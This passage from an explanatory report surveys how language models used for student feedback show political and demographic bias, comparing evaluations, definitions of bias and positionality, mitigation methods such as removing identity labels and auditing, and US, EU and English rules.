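Answers were limited to 30 words, which leaves little room for two sides. Anthropic objected that most people don't use its products this way, and OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the results. The word limit can't explain the differences between models, because Gemini usually fit both sides in, but it may well have made some models look more one-sided than they would in an ordinary conversation.

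Gemini's answer also shows that counting sides is an imperfect way to measure balance. It was the only one that included an argument for using the American military to conquer territory for its resources. By the newspaper's measure, that makes it more balanced, but a teacher might reasonably decide that this question isn't open to debate.

A Swedish study produced quite different results. According to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), researchers had six models write roughly 148,000 texts on 107 political issues before the country's autumn election. They compared the texts with the parties' positions and found that the models favoured no party and usually landed near the middle of Swedish politics. OpenAI's model mostly wrote neutral, balanced texts, while Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender.

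The studies used different tasks and measures, so they don't directly contradict each other. They also compared the models with different political spectrums. Support for publicly funded healthcare is a left-leaning position in the United States, but it would barely distinguish one Swedish party from another. A school in Malmö and a school in Texas could use the same tool and reach opposite conclusions about whether it is neutral.

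### How a tool treats people with political views

A balanced answer can still belittle the student who asked. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses five measures of bias, two of which concern how the model treats the user. *User invalidation* means dismissing the user's viewpoint beyond factual disagreement, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes. *User escalation* means echoing and amplifying the user's political stance, which resembles sycophancy. The other three are presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing political questions without good reason.

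OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 scored each reply from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. The two GPT-5 models tested scored about 30 per cent lower than the earlier models, GPT-4o and o3, whose worst scores were 0.107 and 0.138. Invalidation was rare, but escalation was among the three most common problems. Emotionally charged liberal prompts affected the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT replies show political bias, but that total includes replies such as recipes and computer code, so it is a poor measure of bias in replies to political questions.

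If a teaching tool remembers a student's politics, they can also affect its answers to neutral questions. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) stored typical Republican or Democratic opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination in ChatGPT's memory or in its custom instructions, a box where users describe themselves. They then asked eight questions in new chats, including how to improve the world. ChatGPT apparently inferred a whole political outlook from the four opinions. With Republican opinions in the instructions, its answer recommended securing borders, although none of the opinions concerned immigration. With Democratic ones, it recommended renewable energy and inclusive policies.

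The evidence is thin, however. The study used GPT-4o and mostly collected one answer per question, so some of the differences may be chance. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu also measured how much vocabulary two answers shared, dividing the number of distinct words found in both by the number found in either. The average overlap was 0.24 between the Republican and Democratic users with memory, and 0.23 between the two versions of the same Republican user. This measure can't separate the effect of politics from ordinary variation. The unprompted recommendation on borders is more convincing, and it would concern a teacher who wants all students to consider the same range of problems.

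Anthropic's test resembles a counterfactual audit that varies the political side of the request. It used 1,350 pairs of prompts for similar tasks from opposing perspectives, such as two essays on healthcare policy, one for the Democratic approach and one for the Republican. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether both replies were equally thorough, engaged and well supported. These are the main results from November 2025.

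| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Claude had an advantage in this comparison because its system prompt included instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without system prompts. The choice of judge probably mattered less, since GPT-5's verdicts on even-handedness matched Claude's 92 per cent of the time. These models all have successors now, but Anthropic told the Washington Post in June 2026 that it still tests for bias before every launch. It has published the test so that others can run it.

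Anthropic's test measured whether a model helps both sides equally when asked, so a model can get a perfect score by writing equally persuasive propaganda for each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views in only 35 per cent of its replies. The newspaper's test measured what a model volunteers. This difference may help explain how Grok could do so well on Anthropic's test and still lean left in the newspaper's, though the two tests may also have used different versions of Grok. A teaching tool needs to do well on both. It should criticise an essay for votes at sixteen as carefully as an equally good one against, and it shouldn't volunteer a verdict when a student asks for background. But equal treatment is the wrong target where the evidence is unequal. For example, two essays arguing opposite sides of whether vaccines cause autism shouldn't contain equally strong evidence.

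### The American order on neutral models

The United States has made neutrality a condition of selling language models to the federal government. President Trump (2025), in *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directed agencies to buy only models that follow two principles. Under *truth-seeking*, models must be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under *ideological neutrality*, they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. Suppliers can meet this condition by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, so the order allows something like the transparency that Fisher and colleagues describe.

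The order cites clear failures of neutrality, such as a model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other groups. But it also counts "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that make a model ideological. Some researchers use unconscious bias to explain why students get unequal feedback. Whether they are right is contested, but the order's definition of neutrality treats the question as settled.

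*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the government's budget director, told agencies how to apply the order. It repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI". The memo gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules and lets them ask suppliers for bias test results, including those from tests with paired political prompts. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

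Agencies now apply the order in different ways. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, introduced a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency dropped an earlier draft's ban on partisan judgements after criticism. Suppliers must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately, but the government may still test for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". The Pentagon kept closer to the original wording. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department called compliance mandatory in a memo of 20 October and supplied sample contract language based on both principles.

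None of this binds a school district that buys its own feedback tool. The district could still ask the supplier for the same system prompt and test results, but a test with paired political prompts wouldn't show whether the tool criticises students' essays on both sides equally.

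## Is bias the right name for what these studies find?

Researchers use the word "bias" for very different findings. *A Systematic Analysis of Biases in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and Cambria, 2025) tests four models for five kinds of bias. The test for political bias checks whether a model's news summaries are closer to left-leaning or right-leaning reports of the same events. The test for "alliance bias" has the models vote on 5,602 roll calls from the UN General Assembly and compares their votes with those of real delegations. An unbiased summary would presumably be equally close to both sides, but an unbiased vote is much harder to define. The United States ranked 181st of 200 delegations in agreement with Gemini, which is a fault only if a model ought to vote with the United States.

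The choice of definition also matters in teaching. Suppose a feedback tool receives the same letter about compulsory community service from two eighth-graders, one labelled White and the other Hispanic. It asks the first, "What have you seen that would convince your principal?" It tells the second, "Check your verb endings and use more formal vocabulary." If the labels were swapped, the comments would be too. These comments are invented, but they follow the pattern that Tan and colleagues found, in which feedback for students labelled Hispanic focused more on language and less on evidence and argument.

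"Bias" is a good name for this difference between the students, but it fits less well for defaults the tool applies to every student, such as writing a letter to a principal in formal English. Some researchers would drop the word in both cases.

### A departure from a standard

"Bias" first meant a slant. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) traces the word's arrival in English to the game of bowls, where an unevenly weighted ball rolls in a curve. In statistics, the bias of an estimate is its average value minus the true value. A teacher who always gives a point too few is biased, even though the marks are reliable. Errors that averaged out to zero would make the marks unreliable but not biased.

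The philosopher Thomas Kelly extends this idea beyond statistics. He defines bias as a systematic, non-random departure from a genuine norm or a standard of correctness, according to *Bias*, a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Calling a referee biased for favouring one team is a criticism because he departs from a norm, whereas a coin that lands heads too often departs only from the standard set by fair coins and isn't to blame. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against a separate, non-critical sense of the word. If the word has only a critical sense, researchers can't call a model biased without criticising it.

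Applying this definition to the two comments requires a standard. Suppose a good teacher would devote 30 per cent of her feedback on this letter to grammar, while the tool devotes 50 per cent to it with the label Hispanic and 20 per cent with the label White. Write *s*\* for the teacher's share and *s*(H) and *s*(W) for the tool's. The tool's bias is +20 points for one student and −10 for the other. A counterfactual audit measures the gap between them:

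*D* = [*s*(H) − *s*\*] − [*s*(W) − *s*\*] = *s*(H) − *s*(W) = 30 points.

Because an audit only compares the comments two students get on the same letter, it can find a difference even if nobody agrees on what good feedback is, but it can't show which comment is wrong. If the right share were 20 per cent, only the Hispanic student would have got the wrong feedback, and if it were 50 per cent, only the white student would have. But if the same standard applies to both students, at least one of them got the wrong feedback. Anyone defending the tool would have to argue that ethnicity alone justifies different comments on the same letter.

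This definition is less helpful for deciding which departures matter, because a tool that reliably used a few more semicolons with one group would also count as biased.

### Systematic and unfair discrimination

In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum defined bias in computer systems more narrowly, as systematic and unfair discrimination against some individuals or groups in favour of others. *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman, Brok and colleagues, 1996) explains that discrimination is unfair if the system denies someone an opportunity or a good, or gives them an undesirable outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. Under this definition, a systematic error without an unfair outcome isn't bias, and neither is unfair discrimination that happens only once.

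The grammar comment fits this definition fairly well. Advice on an argument is a good, ethnicity is an inappropriate reason to withhold it, and the pattern is systematic. It is harder to show that the Hispanic student is worse off. If verb errors lose her more marks than weak evidence does, she may have got the more valuable comment, and the tool would have disadvantaged the other student. The definition also requires the system to favour someone, so it doesn't cover a tool that keeps correcting every student's grammar.

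Friedman and Nissenbaum distinguish three sources of bias. *Preexisting* bias comes from society, institutions or the designers. *Technical* bias comes from design problems, such as having to fit something human into categories a computer can process. *Emergent* bias appears only when people use the system, often because they differ from the users its designers expected. For example, much American educational software of the time rewarded competitive, individual play, which could disadvantage students from more cooperative cultures.

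The grammar comment could come from all three sources. The model may have learned from texts that associate Hispanic people with poor English. The school's records reduce a student's background to one word. And once a school connects a general-use model to those records, the model may behave in ways that nobody tested. The comment would look the same in each case, so auditing the tool's output can't separate the sources.

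Eric Brok suggested another distinction, between a system's model of its user and its model of the content. On a voting machine, the height of the display reflects an assumption about the voter, while the list of candidates is content. Friedman and colleagues note that this distinction proved ambiguous in discussion. Feedback illustrates the ambiguity, because an assumption that the student needs help with English changes which parts of her letter the tool discusses.

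Gallegos (2024), in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, defines *social bias* as disparate treatment or outcomes between social groups that arise from historical and structural inequalities of power, so whether a disparity counts depends partly on its origin. If a software fault caused students whose surnames begin with Q to get worse comments, that would be bias by the 1996 definition but probably not social bias. The grammar comment probably qualifies as social bias, but only if it comes from something like a long-standing habit of treating Hispanic students' English as deficient, and an audit can't establish that either.

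### Harmful to whom, and why?

Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology. They found that researchers used "racial bias" for at least three things: a system placing African American names closer to unpleasant words, names changing a system's estimate of the emotion in a sentence, and a filter rating tweets in African American English as more offensive. The filter could get a person's own words removed, while the other two concern text that mentions names. The reviewers found no apparent moral concern behind 32 per cent of the papers, which were often motivated only by performance.

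Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state which behaviours of a system are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why. They distinguish two kinds of harm. *Allocational* harms occur when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between social groups. *Representational* harms occur when it presents some groups less favourably than others, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist. Thirty of the papers gave allocational harms as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Many researchers instead measured stereotypes and assumed that these would eventually lead to allocational harms, such as someone losing out on a job. Blodgett and colleagues object that representational harms matter in their own right.

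The grammar comment may do both representational and allocational harm. It treats the student as someone whose English needs repair, although her letter is identical to the other one. Blodgett and colleagues describe beliefs about language and race that present racialised communities as "needing linguistic intervention". They are writing about African American English, but the description fits this comment closely. The comment may also do allocational harm if the student gets less help with her argument and then a lower mark or no place in an advanced class. Nobody in the essay study revised a letter, so the evidence for representational harm is stronger than the evidence for allocational harm.

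Even the first claim needs some care, because the student sees only her own comment. "Check your verb endings" is an ordinary thing for a teacher to write, so she can't tell that the label prompted it. She might still conclude that her English is her main problem, or discover the difference by comparing comments with a classmate. Researchers would have to ask students how they read the comments, which fits Blodgett and colleagues' advice to start from the experience of the people affected.

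Most of the field seems not to have followed the advice to define bias. Ghosh and Wilson reviewed 189 papers from ten years of leading AI and language technology conferences and found that 155 of them (82 per cent) gave no working definition. Many of these defined a mathematical measure but not what it was supposed to represent. Their abstract places 94 of the 155 in the most recent five years, though their introduction gives a lower figure. These counts don't show whether leaving out a definition became less common, because the number of papers on the subject grew quickly.

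Ghosh and Wilson would use "bias" for any slant and "harm" for what a slant does to people. They compare having a slant to having an opinion, and think slants are impossible to eliminate. This usage would prevent some confusion, but "the tool is biased" would no longer be a complaint, and most teachers and parents would still understand it as one.

### From bias to positionality

Murray-Rust and colleagues think the word "bias" is itself a problem when people use language models for open-ended tasks. They argue that "biased" always means biased relative to some standard, even if nobody states it. When a bank's computer rejects a loan, the law provides a standard, and an auditor can compare decisions. But when someone asks a chatbot for a story or advice, there may be no decision to audit, no alternative output for comparison and no agreed right answer. The word also implies that an unbiased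 output is possible, which they deny.

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers have documented correlations between demographic information in prompts and models' responses, but that it is unclear how to apply more rigorous definitions of fairness, such as group fairness. Group fairness typically requires some outcome, such as loan approval, to occur at the same rate across groups, and a conversation about an essay has no single outcome to count.

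Murray-Rust and colleagues would instead describe a model's *positionality*, the position from which something is said. The idea comes from feminist philosophers such as Donna Haraway and Sandra Harding, who argued that knowledge is always produced by people in particular social positions, and that acknowledging those positions makes research more objective. Many researchers now publish a positionality statement. In theirs, Tan and colleagues say that they identify as female, that they don't share many of the attributes in their prompts, and that one of them used to teach English in a public school.

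Murray-Rust and colleagues list six features of positionality. The first four describe what a position is:

- It is a place from which one sees and speaks.
- It is a condition of saying anything, so even a neutral tone has one.
- It is relative to a subject, an audience and a context.
- It develops in dialogue with people in other positions, and averaging them would lose it.

The other two describe what should follow once a position is clear. Someone states it and takes responsibility for it, and others can challenge it, so holding it has a downside.

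A model's position builds up in layers, from the world's texts to the live conversation, and each layer inherits material from the one below. The lower layers change slowly, while a company can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon. At every layer, Murray-Rust and colleagues distinguish the makers' own positions, the behaviour they intend and the behaviour that results. For example, the makers of C4, a large collection of web text, wanted to filter out harmful content, but their filter also removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ people. The next table lists possible explanations for the grammar comment at each layer, though nobody has traced a real comment this way.

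| Layer | Makers | Intended | What may result |
|---|---|---|---|
| World of texts | Countless authors | Whatever each author wanted | Some texts associate Hispanic people with poor English |
| Corpus | Engineers who collect and filter text | A broad, clean collection | Formal English dominates |
| Training | Raters and safety teams | Helpful, polite replies | A polite tone covers the old association |
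| System prompt | The company that sells the tool | Feedback that suits the student | The model treats ethnicity as a need |
| Application | Platform designers and the school | Comments that draw on school records | The label reaches the model with every essay |
| Conversation | The student | A more convincing letter | Advice about verb endings |

Murray-Rust and colleagues call it a *rupture* when material from a lower layer breaks through a higher one. A stereotype inside a courteous comment would be an example.

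This account adds a lot to the description of the case. It includes people whom an audit of the comments would overlook, such as whoever decided to send ethnicity to the model. It also covers both comments, because the question about persuading the principal comes from a position too, with its own idea of what a good letter does. But nothing in the table establishes that the tool wronged the Hispanic student. Showing that still requires an argument that she should have received the other comment, or one as good.

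### Nowhere, everywhere or somewhere

Companies tend to present their models as even-handed tools with no positions of their own. Murray-Rust and colleagues compare this to a "view from nowhere", the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase for a standpoint that belongs to nobody in particular. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, proposes that a model might instead offer a view from everywhere.

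Neuman starts from John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own class, race, gender, talents or beliefs. Rawls seeks impartiality by hiding people's identities from them, but a language model might approach it by drawing on many identities. It has learned from the writing of rich and poor, conservative and progressive people without being any of them, and it has no childhood, no inherited wealth and nothing to lose when taxes rise.

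Murray-Rust and colleagues reply that this "everywhere" is a particular viewpoint whose origins have been forgotten. It comes from a particular corpus, particular raters, one company's specification and one product's prompt. Neuman concedes much of this. He writes that models are not disinterested, that wealthy and well-connected people produce more of the surviving text, and that any attempt to change how much weight each voice gets is a political choice. He also warns that calling a model's liberal-sounding answers unbiased would treat one historically specific morality as the neutral baseline.

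Even a model that represented everyone equally would need a rule for combining their interests. Suppose one style of feedback improves three students' essays by 10, 10 and 1 points, and another improves each by 6. The first has the higher average, 7 against 6, but the second is better for the student who gains least from the first. Neuman points out that the economist John Harsanyi and Rawls both imagined choosing without knowing who one would be, but Harsanyi favoured maximising average welfare, while Rawls gave priority to the worst off. Choosing between these rules means taking a position, which supports Murray-Rust and colleagues' argument.

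Neuman presents his idea as a hypothesis and proposes tests for it, but he reports no results. A model that reasoned impartially should give the same judgement when identity labels change but material circumstances don't. The models in the essay study did badly on this test, because their comments changed even though the essays stayed the same. This result doesn't refute Neuman, who is mainly concerned with judgements about justice by a model that has no information about identity. But it suggests that learning from many kinds of people doesn't stop a model from stereotyping them.

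One of the tests Neuman suggests would also improve audits of feedback. It uses invented groups, such as Orins and Belans, about whom a model can have learned no stereotypes. Researchers could add "The student is a Belan" to an essay prompt. If the comments changed as much as they do for "Hispanic", the mere presence of a label would explain much of the effect. If they hardly changed, associations with real groups would be the more likely cause.

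### Does feedback on writing lack a standard?

The argument against "bias" depends on the claim that open-ended language supplies no standard for judging outputs. That is plausible for a poem, but feedback on a school essay has most of what Murray-Rust and colleagues say is missing. Anti-discrimination law protects ethnicity. Feedback on the same essay with a different ethnicity label provides the alternative output. And since a tool can't usefully comment on everything, choosing what to mention is close to a decision.

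The assignments also provide part of a standard for judging feedback. The instructions for the letter are to take a position and "support your position with examples". The Mars essay requires claims, evidence, an introduction, a body and a conclusion. Neither prompt mentions grammar or spelling. Tan and colleagues add to this standard by citing research showing that effective feedback goes beyond correcting errors and addresses a learner's goals at several levels, and that students may become discouraged when comments imply distrust in their ability to improve. By this standard, a comment only about verb endings would be poor feedback on the letter for either student.

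Murray-Rust and colleagues could answer that this standard is also a position, since somebody decided what counts as good writing, and teachers disagree about how much grammar to correct. But their main complaint is that the standard usually goes unstated, and a school can state its standard. The claim "biased relative to our feedback policy" is clear enough for a teacher to check and a parent to dispute.

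Their broader point, that no output is free of a position, is hard to deny. Jones and colleagues similarly write that all language use enacts "cultural concepts". A feedback tool can't avoid having some idea of good writing and of how to address a child, but its comments need not change with the child's ethnicity. Those ideas are part of the model's baseline stance, which "positionality" describes better than "bias" because there may be no unbiased version to compare it with. For the avoidable differences in feedback between students, "bias" has the advantage of implying that something should change.

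### Can anyone measure or own a position?

A tool can fail a bias audit, but it is less clear how it could fail an examination of its positionality, because the question "Where is this spoken from?" has an answer for every comment, good or bad. A school district can forbid its supplier to vary feedback by ethnicity, but it can't demand a tool that has no position. It could require the supplier to disclose the tool's position, though the supplier might describe its values in flattering terms. Murray-Rust and colleagues acknowledge that bias is easier to formalise and test than positionality.

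A model's position may also be too unstable to describe. An audit they cite found that the context of the questions explained about 90 per cent of the variation in models' answers to a political test. If a result like that held for feedback, a statement of the model's position would mostly describe the prompt. Their layers allow for this, but a school would then need a new description whenever a company changed its system prompt.

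A deeper difficulty is that a model can't own a positionality statement as a researcher can, by defending it, revising it or losing credibility over it, so it lacks the last two of the six features. Murray-Rust and colleagues accept this and argue only that asking about position helps explain why people believe models more than they should. They place accountability in the whole arrangement of people and systems around the model, which could easily divide responsibility among so many that nobody has enough of it to apologise to the student. Their own survey suggests as much, since statements about makers mostly concern people with little power, such as annotators, while companies offer general claims about their values.

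Murray-Rust and colleagues also consider the ethical objection that they have taken a concept built by and for marginalised people and applied it to corporate machinery. Black feminist thinkers used the concept to explain why others didn't believe Black women enough. Murray-Rust and colleagues hope to preserve its critical purpose by using it to explain why people believe machines too much.

### Deciding when identity matters

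Dunivin, Han and Bollenbacher (2026), in *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation*, think that the usual approach to bias tries to remove the influence of identity, even though a model sometimes needs to consider identity to understand a situation. For example, gender affects how teachers and doctors interpret a child's behaviour, and so whether the child is diagnosed with autism or ADHD. A model that ignores this may repeat their mistakes while appearing objective. Developers still have an incentive to leave identity out, because using it badly causes immediate trouble, while the harm from omitting it is diffuse.

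They propose *bias negotiation*, in which a model considers which identities might be relevant, states what it is taking into account and why, asks for missing context, and invites correction. For the letter about community service, the first step should be enough, because the tool can read the verb endings directly and the student's ethnicity adds no evidence about them. If she had described volunteering at a Spanish-language church and quoted her grandmother, the tool might instead ask whether she wanted to keep the Spanish and explain it to the principal.

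This handles the relevance of identity better than a rule that comments must never differ. But a model could follow the steps fluently and still write the grammar comment. Dunivin and colleagues interviewed several chatbots and found that they sometimes applied principles inconsistently or fell back on generic "fairness talk". Interviews also show only what a chatbot writes when someone brings up identity, which most students asking about an essay won't do. Inviting correction has a similar weakness because it relies on the student noticing that something is wrong, and she has no reason to suspect that the advice about her verbs has anything to do with her being Hispanic.

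## Can the differences be reduced?

Schools and developers can change what they tell a model about a student, change the model itself, or check its comments before students read them. Almost all the evidence on these remedies concerns what models write. No published trial seems to have measured whether any of the remedies helps students learn. The Tennessee and Maryland trials only compared having a tutor with not having one. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025), an audit of gender bias in feedback, leaves practical ways of reducing the bias to future work.

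### Leaving out the labels

The simplest remedy is to delete fields such as race, gender and language status from a student's profile before it reaches the model. The essay study provides good evidence for this. Tan and colleagues estimated that the comments often varied about ten times as much with the labels as with the writers' real characteristics or the essays themselves. A tool that stops sending labels therefore removes the strongest known cause of the differences.

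Some differences will probably remain. Tan and colleagues cite research in which models inferred students' identities from their essays. In their own data, some of the writers' real characteristics had small but statistically significant effects on the comments, which they take as a sign that the models were making similar inferences. A simpler explanation is that English learners' essays may contain more verb errors, which deserve a comment whoever made them. Names are another clue to identity. Software can easily remove them from a profile but may miss one in the middle of an essay.

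Labels have to be deleted where the learning platform connects to the model, because the school's records may still supply a label that a teacher leaves out.

Deleting labels has drawbacks too. A student with dyslexia may want larger type or comments read aloud, although ordinary software can apply these settings without telling the model about the dyslexia. Tan and colleagues cite surveys suggesting that teachers want AI tools to respond to students' identities, so some teachers will object. Deleting labels also leaves the baseline stance unchanged, which in the essay study meant a lot of correction for everyone.

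### Describing the work and the method

A tool can replace the label with evidence of what a student needs, such as the errors in her last two drafts and what she wants to improve. This evidence is more specific than a label, and the student can check it. It also changes as she improves. An error drops out of the description once she stops making it, while "English learner" may stay in her record for years.

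But evidence about a student can have the same effect as a label. A note that she leaves the *-s* off verbs may lead a model to guess that she is an English learner and respond accordingly. Counting errors also means applying a standard, and a program that records "My cousin be tutoring" as a verb error treats a feature of the student's dialect as something she needs help with.

The prompt can also specify how to teach and how much to criticise, which the prompt in the essay study left to the models. A school could tell the model to discuss the argument before the grammar, apply the same rubric to every student and praise only what it can point to in the essay.

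There is some indirect evidence on whether this works. The tutors that Zhao and colleagues tested had instructions to withhold the answer but apparently none about recognising mistakes, and in every subject the gaps between groups were smaller for withholding the answer than for recognising mistakes. That fits the idea that models improvise less when told what to do, but it could also be chance, since the tutors had fewer opportunities to recognise a mistake. Vague appeals to fairness look less promising, because in experiments by Wang and colleagues, telling models to be unbiased made them overlook differences that mattered.

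### Rewriting a prompt

Suppose a feedback tool sends this instruction with a letter about compulsory community service:

> The student is an English language learner. Write feedback that meets the student's needs.

A version based on observed errors and goals might read:

> The student wants to convince her principal and has asked for help with her argument. In her last two drafts, she often left the *-s* off verbs after "he", "she" and "it", but used the past tense correctly. Apply the attached rubric as you would for any eighth-grader. First, discuss the two changes that would most strengthen the argument. If the verb error occurs in this draft, explain it once with an example from her text. Briefly list any other problems for her to return to later.

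The new version limits how much of the feedback can be about her English, without asking the model to ignore it. The list at the end keeps the tool from lowering the standard unnoticed.

An audit would then run both versions on the same few hundred letters, along with some variations:

| Comparison | Question | Result the school wants |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt with and without the label | How large was the original problem? | (Starting point) |
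| New prompt with and without the label added | Does the label still matter? | No difference beyond chance |
| New prompt on letters with and without the verb error | Does the model read the letter or just the description? | The verb comment appears only when the error does |
| New prompt with this error and with one that suggests nothing about the writer's background, such as missing commas | Does the error work as a hidden label? | The same attention to the argument |

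For each comment, the researchers would record what share of it concerns language, how many points it makes about the argument, and whether the model answered the student's question. They should not rely on tone alone. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* warns that measures of sentiment or toxicity miss how feedback frames the task, for example by steering some students toward independent argument and others toward mechanical correctness.

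Suppose the label raises the share of feedback about language from 30 to 50 per cent under the old prompt and from 36 to 38 per cent under the new one (these numbers are invented). The effect of the label has fallen from 20 points to 2, a reduction of

1 − 2/20 = 90 per cent.

But a prompt that produced 60 per cent with and without the label would reduce the effect by 100 per cent and leave every student worse off. The school therefore also needs teachers to judge a sample of the comments.

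### Changing the model

Developers can train a model on comments by good teachers, or reward it for giving equally useful comments when only the label differs. Tan and colleagues think something like this is necessary, because models have had little training in how to respond to different students, and making models larger won't fix that on its own.

Training has had mixed results so far. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning reduced stereotypes linked to users' names, while the training that turned Qwen into TutorRL narrowed some gaps between groups and widened others. The reward has to be chosen carefully, because a model penalized for unequal comments can avoid the penalty by writing the same bland comments for everyone.

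A more direct method changes the model's internal picture of the user, as Chen and colleagues did in their experiments. They developed the method for a dashboard that shows users what the model has inferred about them and lets them correct it. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández used a similar technique to steer models away from stereotyped guesses and toward the identity users had stated.

This has several problems in a school. The school or its supplier needs access to the model's internal numbers, which companies like OpenAI don't provide for their main models. A thirteen-year-old may dislike reading that a computer has classified her as poorly educated, especially if the classification is wrong. Some differences, such as OLMo's response to African American English, don't seem to depend on a guess about the user, so correcting the guess would probably not reduce them.

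A more modest version needs no access to the model. The tool could show the student the description it sends with her essay, including the word "unmotivated", and let her edit it.

### Testing a tool before buying it

A school district can also run counterfactual audits before it signs a contract, and reject tools that fail. Zhao and colleagues call testing tutors before they reach classrooms "an ethical prerequisite", and have published their questions, prompts and code.

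Testing single comments on essays takes much less computation than testing dialogues. For GPT-5-mini alone, Zhao and colleagues needed 126,175 requests and about 101 million tokens (the pieces of words that models process), even with their reduced set of questions. Tan and colleagues repeated their analysis with different numbers of essays and found that the main themes were stable with 300 or more essays per condition. A large district could collect that many, or several small ones could pool their essays.

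A district should test the finished product, including its system prompt and connection to student records, since the same model may behave differently in another product. It should keep its test essays secret, because a supplier could tune its tool to pass a public test. It must repeat the audit whenever the supplier changes the model or the prompt.

Even then, passing is weak evidence of fairness. Zhao and colleagues state that their benchmark doesn't certify a tutor as fair to real students. One reason is that it mostly varies one trait at a time, and a tutor's treatment of a low-income immigrant girl may not be the sum of how it treats low-income students, immigrants and girls. An audit also reduces differences only if the district can drop the tool or make the supplier fix it.

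### Disclosure and review by a teacher

If suppliers disclosed their prompts and teaching priorities, as Tan and colleagues want, schools could object to methods they disagree with. But publishing the prompt isn't enough, because few people would have objected to the prompt used in the essay study. A useful disclosure would also list the student records the model receives and include audit results. A general statement of the supplier's position or values would be even less informative than the prompt.

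Disclosure is also of little use unless the people it reaches have some influence. *Would You Want an AI Tutor?* (2025) argues that schools and universities often adopt these tools without systematically consulting the people affected. It proposes a framework for finding out whose concerns matter in a particular setting. Students and parents could, for example, help decide whether a tool should mark dialect as an error.

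Teachers are the last safeguard. Tan recommends that they read the feedback before passing it on, and *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of the risks of language models in education, also advises them to check what models write. The Hechinger Report points out that checking slows down feedback whose main attraction is speed. If a teacher has 120 students and spends two minutes on each set of comments, checking them all takes four hours.

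A teacher reviewing the feedback would probably catch a remark about "young Black leaders". She is much less likely to notice that a comment lacks a question about evidence, because she sees one comment at a time and the pattern only appears across many. She may also share the bias, as the experiments on positive feedback suggest. A tool could help by showing what it would have written without the student's profile, next to what it did write. She could then check how the profile changed each comment, though nobody seems to have tested whether teachers would catch more problems this way.

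### What European and English rules require

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. In education, these include systems that decide on admission, evaluate learning outcomes, assess which level of education suits a student or watch for cheating during tests. Their providers must have procedures to detect, prevent and correct bias that could lead to illegal discrimination.

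Most feedback tools are apparently not high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) distinguish *summative* evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification, from *formative* evaluation, which helps a student improve. A system that proposes marks for a test that counts toward the final grade is high-risk, while systems that only give feedback and tutors that adapt to the student are not. An assistant that does both is high-risk if teachers use its reports to decide grades.

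The distinction is reasonable if we consider immediate consequences, but it leaves out nearly everything in the essay study. It is also less clear than it seems, since comments on a draft can affect the mark for the final version. The guidelines may still change, and Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026.

The duties for high-risk systems in education don't apply yet either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, amended the Act and postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their makers substantially modify them later, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The 2030 deadline probably matters for many state schools.

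The amendment also makes some audits easier. It lets providers and users of any AI system process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and they follow certain safeguards. They must first consider synthetic or less sensitive data, so they would normally test with invented labels before using real students' records. Orrick notes that the amendment doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias.

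England's standards for AI in schools do cover feedback tools. Under the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025), last updated on 19 January 2026, suppliers should state what a product is for and which learners it is meant for. Suppliers should test the product, including each new version, with "a diverse and realistic range of potential users". They should also assess its risks, provide a way to complain and make their policies on AI safety decisions available. Schools have a legal duty to consider the need to eliminate discrimination.

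The standards don't specify a test that compares replies to different students, so a supplier could try its tool on a varied group of students and never notice that identical essays get different comments. Other rules in the standards might reduce differences indirectly. Products shouldn't flatter users, and those for learners should avoid statements such as "I think" and anything that implies a personal identity. These rules would prevent comments like "I love your confidence" and "girls like us" for everyone, but they wouldn't stop a tool from focusing on evidence for some students and grammar for others.

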